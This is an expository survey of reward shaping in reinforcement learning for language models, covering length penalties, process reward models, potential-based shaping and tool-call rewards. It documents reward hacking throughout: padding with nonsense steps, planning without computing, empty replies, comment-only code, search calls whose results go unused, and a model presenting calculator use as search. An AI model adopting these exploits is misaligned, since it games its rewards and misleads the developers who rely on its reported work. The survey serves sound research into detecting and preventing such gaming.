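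A length penalty can teach a model shortcuts that appear in other tasks, even when its accuracy in mathematics doesn't fall. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, penalizing length only in correct answers, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 held up. They then asked the original and trained models to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one. The original model checked each word and was right 94% of the time, compared with 84% for the trained model. In half of its failures, the trained model had checked whole paragraphs at once and found no mistakes. It went back to checking word by word when asked to work step by step. With 100 attempts per model, the drop in accuracy is suggestive but not conclusive. One benefit of the training was that when a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, its reasoning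 was more likely to acknowledge relying on the hint.

### Shrinking and growing without a length reward

Removing the length term does not guarantee a sensible length. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained models to explain whether a post broke a policy and then answer true or false. The developers wanted useful explanations, but when the reward depended only on the final label, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some were nearly meaningless.

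The shrinkage also distorted the measured rate of factual errors, which fell during training mainly because shorter explanations made fewer claims that could be wrong. Liu, Lu and colleagues found no improvement in how well the reasoning reflected the policy.

They then added a reward for explanations within a target length range. On one task, this raised the F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms into one measure of accuracy, from 0.47 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.49. Adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning, scored against a list of criteria, raised the scores to 0.60 and 0.61, respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the results suggest that longer explanations were not enough by themselves.

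*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on questions about audio, responses shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO. With a reward for good reasoning steps but no length penalty, they grew without limit. Using both the reward and the penalty kept the length stable.

A length penalty can also limit the gaming of another reward. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a second model to score answers to open-ended requests. The policy wrote longer and longer answers without reasoning for longer first. The researchers added a penalty that begins when the answer is 512 tokens longer than the reasoning and reaches its maximum when the difference is 2,048 tokens, along with a separate penalty for answers over 1,024 tokens. Response length then grew more steadily.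 But the first penalty depends only on the difference between the two lengths, so a policy could also avoid it by padding its reasoning.

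## Rewards for individual reasoning steps

A length reward treats every token alike, but developers can also score each step of a solution to reward the policy for sound reasoning and penalize it for mistakes. The scores usually come from a process reward model, a second model trained to judge one step at a time. A step may be a sentence, a paragraph, a numbered item or, for an agent, a single action.

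### How a process reward model works

A process reward model reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and outputs a score for the current step. It is trained on labelled steps. For PRM800K, a widely used dataset, people judged whether each step was correct. A cheaper method is to have another model continue the solution from each step. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sampled eight completions of every partial solution and labelled its latest step correct if any completion reached the right answer.

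Some of these labels describe whether a step is correct in itself, and others describe how likely it is to lead to the right answer (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). A true but pointless step can do well on both, since it contains no error and leaves the problem as solvable as before.

Step scores are attractive because failed attempts often start well, but basic GRPO treats a correct opening like the rest of the failed rollout. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 88% of 3,000 wrong responses contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. On eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. Each problem had up to 32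 such openings, with 32 continuations from each, so the extra attempts probably explain some of these successes.

Process reward models are good at choosing among finished answers. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each competition problem in the MATH dataset. Its picks were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single answer. But those answers came from a fixed model, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy changes in response to the scores, including the mistaken ones.

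### Why summing the scores invites gaming

The usual way to add step scores to a reward for correctness C is to sum them:

R = C + α × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K).

Here s₁ to s_K are the scores of the K steps, and α is their weight. Suppose α is 1, a correct answer earns 1, and a trivial step, such as restating the question, scores 0.1. Twenty trivial steps then earn 2.0, twice as much as a correct answer.

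A policy can keep collecting the step reward, like the targets in the boat race, but it earns the correctness reward only once. When rollouts differ by dozens of steps, correctness therefore has little influence on which ones the algorithm reinforces. The sum of the two rewards doesn't favour wrong answers in themselves, because a policy could collect both by solving the problem and then padding the solution.

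Whether the policy gains by adding steps or leaving them out depends on where zero lies on the scoring scale. If a typical step scores −0.1, each extra step lowers the total reward, so the policy gains by writing as few as possible. If a typical step scores 0.1, the policy gains by padding, but subtracting 0.2 from every score would reward stopping early instead, without changing how the steps rank. Experiments have produced both padding and early stopping.

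### Padding, planning and empty answers

Gao and colleagues gave an early account of padding. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics using PPO, with a weight of 5 on correctness and 1 on the step scores. Before this training, the model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. Training on correctness alone raised this to 30.6%, but adding the summed step scores lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the data.

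The responses had grown longer and filled with tiny steps, some only a single word or an emoji. In one example, which earned a total reward of 146.42, the policy opened with vague steps such as "Solve", which scored above 0.9, then wrote nonsense steps such as "Step nothing", which scored 0.13. The nonsense steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20, so 25 to 42 of them earned as much reward as a correct answer.

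To check that the scores were the cause, Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution themselves, either by adding nonsense steps or by repeating a step from the middle. The padded versions received much higher rewards than the original.

Cheng and colleagues found a different failure when they trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems. When the scores for the reasoning steps were summed, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not the reward also included correctness. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. The policy had learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to apply, ending with a step to add up the results, but never calculated anything. Planning steps had scored well and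 calculation steps had often contained errors, so the update made planning more likely and calculation less likely.

Another failure came from how the advantage was calculated. One version subtracted the average step reward of the other responses in the group from the reward for each step. If that average is 0.1 and a response has a total of 0.6, it keeps 0.5 when written as one step but only 0.1 when written as five. The scorer divided responses at blank lines, so the policy stopped leaving blank lines and wrote entire solutions as one step. One of these solutions gave the median of a triangle as √545, or about 23.3, instead of 30, and the scorer could not locate the error because the whole derivation was a single step. Subtracting a baseline that did not depend on the number of steps removed the incentive to merge them.

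When step scores were the only reward, the policy most often failed by writing almost nothing. It answered mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. A process reward model of this kind scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score cannot reflect the fact that no solution follows. It gave high scores to polite openings, which contain no mathematical errors.

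### Splitting one step into many

A policy can still have an incentive to change the number of steps when the total reward is bounded. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a process reward model only to find the first mistake in a wrong response. The prompt told the policy to number its steps, and the first step to score below 0.8 counted as the mistake. A correct response earned 1. A wrong one earned 0.5, which was credited to the text before the mistake and could not be increased by padding.

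The policy learned to keep credit for more of its text by dividing it into smaller steps. If a five-sentence step has an error in its last sentence, the whole step gets no credit, but the first four sentences would get credit if each sentence were its own step. The number of steps rose rapidly in training. In a published example, the policy and a model trained with the repaired reward both solved an algebra problem correctly, but the policy used 26 numbered steps and the other model used four.

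The repair withholds credit from the last tokens of the correct opening, removing as many tokens as the prompt contains, so small steps just before the error earn little. For Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 33.7% with ordinary GRPO, 34.4% with the splittable reward and 35.4% with the repair. The policy therefore gamed the splittable reward without losing accuracy, and a developer tracking only correct answers would have missed it. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on the step markers the policy writes, and that their choice of cut is unlikely to be best everywhere.

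Accuracy also depended on the size of the reward. It was stable when the credit for a correct opening was between 0.3 and 0.7, but fell to 33.0% at 0.9, which is lower than with ordinary GRPO. With a credit of 0.9, a failed attempt with a correct opening earns nearly as much reward as a successful one.

### Long, plausible and wrong

Summing step scores can also reward reasoning that looks sound line by line but reaches the wrong answer, which is harder to spot in a sample of responses than nonsense. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, measured this incentive in VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 responses to 5,750 exam-style questions. Each line of reasoning is labelled +1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor. A correct response with four good lines earns 4 + 1 = 5, including one point for the correct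 answer, but a wrong response with nine good lines and one poor line earns 9 − 1 = 8.

Correct responses made up 52.2% of the dataset, but only 7.4% of all responses were correct and also had the highest total reward for their question. Another 3.2% had the highest total but were wrong, so about three in ten of the top-scoring responses were wrong.

The remaining 44.8% were correct responses that did not score highest. They are weaker evidence of gaming, because many may have scored below a longer response that was also correct. Forbes and colleagues analysed existing responses and did not train a policy. Their figures show that the reward can favour long, wrong reasoning, and the padding experiments suggest that a policy would exploit this.

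### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into the same problem long before language models. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the classic paper about this problem, describes an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent received a reward for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward on every lap.

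The classic paper is by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their solution is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay the agent for changes in potential. For a move from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, though researchers working on language models often set it to 1. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus everything the policy has written so far.

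The proof for an episode that ends after T moves is short. With γ = 1, the added rewards are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope. If the developer sets the potential of every finished episode to 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). All rollouts from the same prompt share that starting state, so they all lose or gain the same amount, and the policy with the highest average reward is the same as before. (With γ below 1, the discounted sum is γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the argument still holds.)

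A circular path therefore earns no net reward. If states A, B and C have potentials of 2, 5 and 3, going from A to B to C and back to A earns +3, −2 and −1, which add up to 0. A language model never returns to an earlier state, because its text only grows. The equivalent is a step that leaves the potential unchanged, which earns 0 however often the policy repeats it.

Developers can easily forget to set the final potential to 0. Suppose the potential is the estimated chance of solving the problem, which starts at 0.3, rises to 0.6, stays there during a trivial step and ends at 0.9. The steps earn 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and finishing the response then deducts 0.9, for a total of −0.3. If the developer leaves out that last deduction, the total is 0.6, and the policy can raise it by ending on text that the scorer overrates. The possible gain is limited, but the added reward is no longer guaranteed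 to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that depends on the states and actions but lacks this form changes the best policy in at least one task. Such a reward may still be harmless in a given task, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Adapting the guarantee to step scores

A raw step score is not a difference of potentials. Forbes and colleagues adapt two later methods that turn almost any added reward into a safe one. The simpler, generalized reward matching or GRM, subtracts the average step score of the response from each step:

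F′ₜ = Fₜ − average of F over the response.

Subtracting the average, 1/3, from scores of 1, 1 and −1 gives 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The new scores always add up to zero, so the response's total reward equals its reward for correctness, even if the response contains padding or plausible errors.

Their other method, ADOPS, adjusts the step scores based on the final result. It raises the scores of correct responses whose total is below the highest the policy has obtained, and lowers the scores of wrong responses that would otherwise match them. Correct responses then always score higher than wrong ones, but wrong responses can still have different scores.

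Forbes and colleagues prove that both methods leave the best policies unchanged. On the VersaPRM data, under both methods, every correct response received the top score for its question and no wrong response did. For GRM this follows from the arithmetic, so the measurement confirms the calculation but does not show that a policy would learn well from these scores.

### What the theorem does not promise

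The guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how quickly training will find that policy or whether it will find it at all. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, explains that potential-based shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so the exact advantages do not change. This implies that any benefit must come from faster learning while the estimates of those advantages are still poor.

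A good potential helps by signaling success or failure earlier. According to Klassen, the ideal one is the optimal value function, which for a mathematics problem is the chance of success from the current text if the policy writes the rest perfectly. A poor potential can mislead the policy for as long as a good one would help it. If the scorer gives 0.8 to a plausible dead end and 0.2 to the opening of a real solution, the policy is rewarded for the dead end immediately, and that reward is subtracted only when the response ends. With unlimited training, the policy would learn that the early gain is worthless, but a run of a few hundred steps may end before it does.

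The policy also has to sample correct solutions before training can reinforce them. On a problem where all eight rollouts fail, ADOPS can still leave the wrong responses with different rewards, and GRPO will reinforce whichever has the best step scores, as it did with well-formatted wrong answers. This is consistent with the theorem, because a correct solution would have earned a higher reward.

With basic GRPO, both GRM and potential-based shaping are safe but have no effect. The algorithm uses one total reward per rollout, and under GRM the step scores add nothing to that total. With potential-based shaping, they add the same constant to every rollout from a prompt, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. To benefit from the shaping, a developer needs an algorithm that credits steps separately.

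Many algorithms credit a step only with the rewards that come after it, assuming that the step cannot affect earlier rewards. GRM breaks that assumption because it subtracts the average score from each step's score, and the average depends on every step. Take a solution whose first two steps score 1. If the last step is correct but the scorer wrongly gives it −1, the average is 1/3, and the last step receives −4/3 plus 1 for the correct answer, or −1/3. If the last step is wrong but scores 1, the average is 1 and the last step receives 0. The wrong last step therefore gets more credit, even though the correct response has a total reward of 1 and the wrong one has 0. To keep the guarantee, the algorithm would have to credit each step with the total reward or subtract the averages at the end.

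### Clipping, differences and the minimum

Several simpler repairs aim only to stop padding. Gao and colleagues proposed two. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces anything positive with zero:

clipped score = min(s − η, 0).

Under the first repair, good steps get 0 and bad steps get a negative reward, so no step can add to the total. The other repair, called Delta, gives each step a reward equal to its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no step reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. When the step rewards are added up, all the scores cancel except s₁, the score of the first step, much as they do in potential-based shaping. The policy writes the first step, so s₁ can vary between rollouts, unlike the potential of the prompt.

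Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest step score, which developers already commonly use when choosing among finished answers with a process reward model. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one a return equal to that lowest score, and gives later steps a return of 0. In practice, it uses a smooth approximation that multiplies each score s by a weight proportional to exp(−s/0.1), so the lowest scores largely determine the return.

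The table applies these rules to a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and to the same solution after the policy adds 20 trivial steps that score 0.1 each. The clipping threshold is 0.5.

| Rule | Step reward before padding | After padding | How a policy can still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.1 | 4.1 | Add any step with a positive score |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.18 | Repeat steps that score above the average |
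| Clipping | −0.1 | −8.1 | Leave out steps that might score badly |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | Open with a step that scores well |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.1 | Write only a few safe steps |
| Subtract the average (GRM) | 0 | 0 | Not through the total |

Averaging the step scores appears to prevent gaming in this example only because the extra steps score badly. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a correct solution enough times, the solution's average score rose above the original's. The repeated version also outscored the original when they subtracted a fixed penalty for each step.

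In training, clipping and Delta each prevented the collapse. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct reached 30.3% on MATH with clipping, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, against 30.6% when trained on correctness alone. Standardising the scores without limiting them only delayed the collapse, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five. The repaired step rewards improved on correctness alone only slightly at best. Across six Qwen models, combining clipping with Delta changed MATH accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points.

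Forbes and colleagues also tested Delta on the VersaPRM data. The share of responses that were correct but scored below the top fell from 44.8% to 0.6%, while the share that were wrong and at the top rose from 3.2% to 13.5%. This rise overstates the problem, because far more responses tie for first place under Delta, where the total depends on little more than the first label and the final result. Wrong responses made up about 21% of those at the top, down from 30% with the plain sum. Delta reduced the problem but did not remove it, which is consistent with the first score remaining in the total.

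Cheng and colleagues report that the minimum gave larger gains in average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run. The combined runs used correct answers for only a tenth of the training problems.

| Starting model | Before training (%) | Correctness only (%) | Minimum step score only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
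| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored five points higher on average with the combined reward than with the correctness-only reward, but almost all of that difference comes from AMC 2023, a small competition set where it scored 82.5% with the combined reward and 60% without it. On the other four benchmarks, the difference averages 0.6 points. For the other two models, it averages more than three points on those four benchmarks, so step scores probably did help. Runs that used step scores also needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of correctness-only training on MATH-500.

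Scoring a response by its lowest-scoring step delayed gaming but did not prevent it. When step scores were the only reward, the policy still began producing empty pleasantries around training step 270, as correctness fell sharply and the step reward rose. A response with a single harmless step can score well this way because it has no bad step to lower its minimum. Having correct answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to keep training stable.

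That protection failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B. At step 361, long, repetitive responses that still contained the right answer began to pass the correctness check, and training collapsed within five updates. Counting these responses as wrong did not help much, because the policy began repeating itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

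Another option is to gate step rewards on the outcome. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues describes a programming method that rewards good reasoning only when the code passes its tests, and a mathematics method that compares step scores only among correct answers. Both give up the original appeal of step scores, which was learning from failed attempts. Liu, Yu and colleagues did the opposite and rewarded steps only in failed attempts, which is where the step-splitting arose. Liu, Xu and colleagues find the case for process reward models much clearer for choosing among answers than for reinforcement learning, where rewarding only the outcome sometimes works better.

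## Rewards for using tools

An agent's step can be a tool call, and a program can count these calls without judging whether they helped. Agents use search engines to find facts the model never learned, code to do arithmetic the model may get wrong, and image tools to enlarge details too small to read. Developers reward tool calls because a policy trained only on its final answers sometimes stops making them. They also penalise calls because they take time and cost money.

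### Calls that do nothing

*DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that reads images, to write Python code while answering questions. Without a reward for code, the model's early programs often failed to run, and it gradually stopped writing them and answered after a little reasoning. When a bonus for writing code was added, the model at first wrote programs that worked. Later it came to write exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments.

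*CodeDance* (2025) reports that a model rewarded for every successful tool call submitted code containing only comments. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer skips, so the code ran without an error. The measured success rate of the calls went up, but they contributed nothing to the answers.

Gating the bonus on a correct answer does not prevent empty tool calls. Hong and colleagues took their bonus from an earlier model, DeepEyes, and *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) describes the DeepEyes version as given only for correct answers. A policy that can already answer a question still earns the bonus by adding an empty call. Gating worked for brevity bonuses because the policy had been giving up correctness to collect them, whereas adding an empty call barely affects correctness.

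The incentive to call tools is clearest on easy questions, where the policy needs them least, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation strengthens it there, as it did for format on hard questions. If all eight answers in a group are correct and four include a tool call, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, however small the bonus.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a related behaviour in a released model. In this "calculator hacking", GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, puts the rate in the later GPT-5.4 at 35.2 per 100,000 conversation turns. OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking. A reward for searching would explain it, but other rewards could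 too.

### Tool-call hacking in search agents

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that answer questions by searching. It defines tool-call hacking as earning high reward through well-formed calls and correct answers while the agent's reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. According to the paper, search is more vulnerable than code because a failed calculation is usually visible, whereas a model may already know the fact it appears to look up. The comment-only programs suggest that code is vulnerable too when the call itself earns a reward.

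The agents they criticise had no separate bonus for calls. Their reward was

R = λ × format + (1 − λ) × answer,

where the format check covers the layout of tool calls, and λ sets its share of the total. If the policy already knows the answer, any well-formed search leads to full reward, whatever the search returns.

One symptom of tool-call hacking is narrow or repetitive calling. Ma and colleagues track it with the entropy of the calls. If a share pᵢ of calls goes to tool i and there are K tools, the measure is

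−(sum over tools of pᵢ × ln pᵢ) / ln K.

The normalized entropy of an agent's tool calls equals 1 when the agent uses every tool equally and 0 when it uses only one. Ma and colleagues retrained DeepResearcher, an existing search agent, with a larger set of tools, and this entropy fell during training. In the final model, 94.6% of calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that reads the pages a search finds. If a third tool received the rest, the entropy was about 0.22.

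A narrow pattern of tool use is weak evidence of gaming, since an agent may use mostly web search because it works best. But the retrained agent also scored lower on five of seven question sets than the original agent, which had only web tools, so it had probably not learned to use the additional tools well.

The other symptom is that the agent's reasoning and answers stay the same when the retrieved content changes. To test for this, researchers alter what a tool returned and check whether the agent continues differently. In their most extreme version, Ma and colleagues kept the structure of the tool's response but replaced all its text with the word "content". DeepResearcher then wrote that it had found the information and would check something else next. Nothing in the response could have supported that statement, so this is much better evidence than the call counts. Ma and colleagues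 describe the behaviour as consistent across questions, but they give only one example and no rate.

### Rewarding the use of evidence

Their remedy, also called Proof-of-Use, gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each tool response, the policy must state whether the response was helpful and cite the passages it will use, and only then continue reasoning. The reward has three parts:

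- **Citation:** a step earns +1 if its tags are valid, the cited passages exist, and the verdict matches the citations ("helpful" with at least one, "unhelpful" with none). Otherwise it earns −1. The scores are averaged over the steps.
- **Sensitivity:** the trainers pick one validly cited step at random, alter the passages and recompute the probability that the policy would call them helpful. If it had said yes, they replace the cited passages with unrelated text and reward the fall in probability, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If it had said no, they insert a relevant-looking passage written by a language model and reward the rise.
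- **Answer:** this is α × support + (1 − α) × correctness. A second model scores how well the cited passages support the answer, and the weight α shrinks as the policy's average accuracy rises.

The total reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the overall format is invalid. Ma and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate solutions by GPT-5, then trained it with this reward. The table gives unweighted averages over the seven question sets. A language model judged accuracy, and F1 here measures word overlap with the reference answer.

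| Agent | Judged accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher, web tools only | 61.8 | 53.9 |
| DeepResearcher, larger set of tools | 60.2 | 52.6 |
| Proof-of-Use, imitation only | 41.9 | 35.5 |
| Proof-of-Use, full training | 67.4 | 57.2 |

With the larger set of tools, Proof-of-Use beats DeepResearcher by 7.2 points when a language model judges the answers, but by only 4.6 when they are scored by word overlap. The overlap figure is safer to rely on, because a language model's judgment of correctness was also part of the training reward. The comparison also lacks an agent that imitated GPT-5 and then trained on ordinary rewards, so some of the gain may come from the imitation. Proof-of-Use also lost less accuracy when Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool. On a set of biomedical questions, its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 43.9%, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9% to 31.8%.

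The new reward also has gaps. The sensitivity term tests the policy's judgement of the passages instead of its final answer, so a policy could learn to recognise relevant text and still answer from memory. The agent also receives the process terms even when its answer is wrong. An agent that cites its passages properly, scores 0.7 for sensitivity and gives a wrong, unsupported answer gets a total of (1 + 0.7 + 0) / 3, or about 0.57. An agent that answers correctly from memory without searching gets nothing for citation and presumably nothing for sensitivity, so its total is at most 0.33. The reward therefore favours searching even when the agent doesn't need to.

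### A call penalty that ended tool use

ScienceOne AI, a developer of scientific models, ran into the opposite problem with a penalty on calls. Its model, described in *S1-VL* (2026), has 32 billion parameters and writes Python code to crop, enlarge or annotate an image, up to eight times per question. The original reward was

R = 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × efficiency.

The efficiency score was 1 for zero or one tool call and fell with each further call. The developers wanted to discourage repeated cropping, but a policy that never cropped also got the maximum score.

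By itself, this only made zero calls as good as one, but the consistency score favored making none. For an answer without a crop, a language model checked only whether the reasoning led to the answer. For an answer with a crop, the score also depended on whether the last cropped image contained enough information, so the policy could lose points in one more way. Answering directly was also more stable early in training, and the policy ended up never calling the tool.

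ScienceOne AI changed the formula to

R = 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × consistency + 0.1 × efficiency + 0.1 × bonus.

The bonus is 1 if the policy makes at least one call and 0 otherwise. For n calls, efficiency is now 0 when n = 0, 1 when n = 1, and

½ × (1 + cos(π × (n − 1) / 7))

for two to eight calls. The table works out both rewards for a correct answer with sound reasoning. It assumes that the original efficiency score fell along the same curve, and that a useful crop scores 0.8 and a useless one 0.

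| Tool use | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One call, useful crop | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| One call, useless crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Eight calls, last crop useful | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The revision removes the incentive to avoid tools but creates one to call them needlessly. A useless crop now earns more reward than no crop, and so do eight unnecessary calls. A policy could also pass the crop check by selecting almost the whole image as its crop, which would still contain the information.

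According to ScienceOne AI, the revised reward eliminated the collapse. Its evidence is a comparison of reward curves, which is hard to interpret because the two formulas give different rewards for the same behaviour. Call rates would have shown whether the collapse had stopped. This stage of training raised the final model's score on one test of high-resolution images from 86.4% to 91.4% and left its score on a medical benchmark unchanged at 62.1%. These scores are consistent with useful cropping but do not show how many of the calls were necessary.

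### A tool bonus and a curiosity bonus

Kim and colleagues measured call rates directly. They started from Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to zoom in on parts of an image, and trained it on 1,200 questions about how objects in a photograph are arranged in space. Zooming sometimes helps with such questions, but many need only a view of the whole scene. The researchers compared training on correct answers alone with two added rewards:

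- **Tool bonus:** a correct answer earns extra if the rollout includes at least one zoom.
- **Curiosity bonus:** any rollout with a zoom earns α × max(H − rate, 0), where the rate is the share of rollouts on that question that zoom and H is a target. A separate penalty applies above a maximum number of calls.

With the curiosity bonus, the share of rollouts with a zoom rose to nearly 100% within 20 training steps, although the bonus shrinks as calls become common and disappears at the target rate. Accuracy was only marginally higher than with a reward for correct answers alone. The bonus formula does not explain why calls overshot the target. The policy may have learned to zoom on questions with few calls and carried the habit over to the rest, since all questions update the same parameters.

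The tool bonus also raised the tool-call rate to 100%. The table shows accuracy on 3DSRBench, which tests the skill the model was trained on, and on CV-Bench-3D, a separate test of depth perception. At the start, Mini-o3 zoomed in during about 20% of rollouts and scored 54.5% on 3DSRBench and 77.6% on CV-Bench-3D.

| Training | Rollouts with a zoom at the end | 3DSRBench (%) | CV-Bench-3D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
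| Correct answers only | about 2% | 59.2 | 76.7 |
| Correct answers only, tools banned | 0% | 58.1 | – |
| Tool bonus | 100% | 59.9 | 74.5 |
| Entropy term | about 3% | 62.9 | 78.8 |
| Entropy term, tools banned | 0% | 57.8 | – |

Compared with training on correct answers alone, the bonus raised the score by 0.7 points on the first test and lowered it by 2.2 on the second. Partway through training, the policy with the bonus zoomed about three times as often per question as the one without it, but its crops overlapped one another just as much. Its written reasoning also grew shorter. By the definition used for other shaping terms, the policy gamed the bonus, since it made far more calls without inspecting more of the image.

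The entropy term rewards less predictable text, the reverse of the low-entropy reward used in training without correct answers. It applies only when the policy's average entropy falls below a target. The run with this term had the best accuracy on both tests, even though the policy had almost stopped zooming by the end. The same term gave no improvement when tools were banned. Kim and colleagues conclude that tools can act as scaffolding, because exploring an image with them early in training improves the policy's later answers without them.

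One of the two comparisons that support this idea is stronger than the other. Banning tools without the entropy term lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, which could be noise between runs. The language model that identified the chosen options also disagreed with human checkers on 4.4% of a sample. Banning tools with the entropy term lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, which is harder to dismiss. The rewards ranked in the same order on medical images for a different model with several image tools, with accuracy of 46.3% when only correct answers were rewarded, 47.2% with a tool bonus and 48.8% with the entropy term.

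### Bonuses for checking and revising

Developers can also reward an agent for careful habits such as checking a draft. In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) prove that such a bonus can change which policy is best. In their example, an agent chooses between SUBMIT, which completes the task and earns 1, and CHECK, which leads to failure and earns 0. If CHECK carries a bonus above 1, the agent earns the most reward by choosing CHECK, even though it then fails the task.

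A bonus that large is unlikely, but the example needs it only because checking ruins the task. Suppose instead that submitting at once succeeds 80% of the time, and that each needless check uses up some of the agent's budget and lowers the success rate by two percentage points. With a bonus of 0.05 per check, the average rewards are

- no check: 0.80
- one check: 0.78 + 0.05 = 0.83
- two checks: 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86.

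An unnecessary step increases the average reward whenever its bonus is larger than the reward lost through lower success. Gating, which gives the bonus only for successful tasks, does not fix this case, because the average reward with one check is still 0.78 × 1.05, or about 0.82. The proposition, like the theorem of Ng and colleagues, shows only that such tasks exist. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem, but Yi and Song chose to reward only the final result.

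In one study, a small controller learned to decide when a separate, fixed language model should search, draft, check, revise or submit. Across six kinds of task, the controller checked before submitting in 113 of 1,080 test episodes, up from 1 before training, although checking earned no reward by itself. The study also tested a rule that forced a check every time. On an adapted set of customer-service tasks, the trained controller raised the average score by 18.2 points, and the forced check raised it by 0.1. On database tasks, the controller raised the score by 13.2 points, and the forced check lowered it by 0.5.

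These results suggest that outcome reward can teach an agent when a check is worthwhile, which a flat bonus cannot. However, each setting had only 20 held-out tasks, and the forced check did slightly better than the controller in three of the eight. On research questions, the controller also submitted too early in 25% more of the episodes.

### An early bonus or outcome reward alone

The best argument for a bonus for tool calls is that a policy cannot learn the value of calls it never makes. If 20% of rollouts include a call, about 83% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one. If only 2% do, that falls to about 15%, and in the remaining groups the algorithm cannot compare answers with and without a tool. Hong and colleagues' policy stopped writing code while its programs were still failing, so it never learned how useful working programs could be. With the bonus, it did write working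 code for a while.

But after the policy had learned to run code, it kept collecting the bonus and then replaced the code with comments. Unnecessary tool calls can also reduce accuracy. When ScienceOne AI's worked examples included image operations that added little, the model called tools more often than necessary. It scored 51.4% on the medical benchmark, compared with 58.4% when the developers had removed those operations.

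Training on worked examples can replace the bonus for using tools. In Hong and colleagues' final recipe, the model first imitated successful solutions that used tools, then trained with rewards for accuracy and format only. It scored 28.3% on a benchmark that combines perception, search and reasoning, compared with 22.3% for the original model with the same search tools. It also learned to match tools to tasks, mostly cropping images for perception and running calculations for mathematics.

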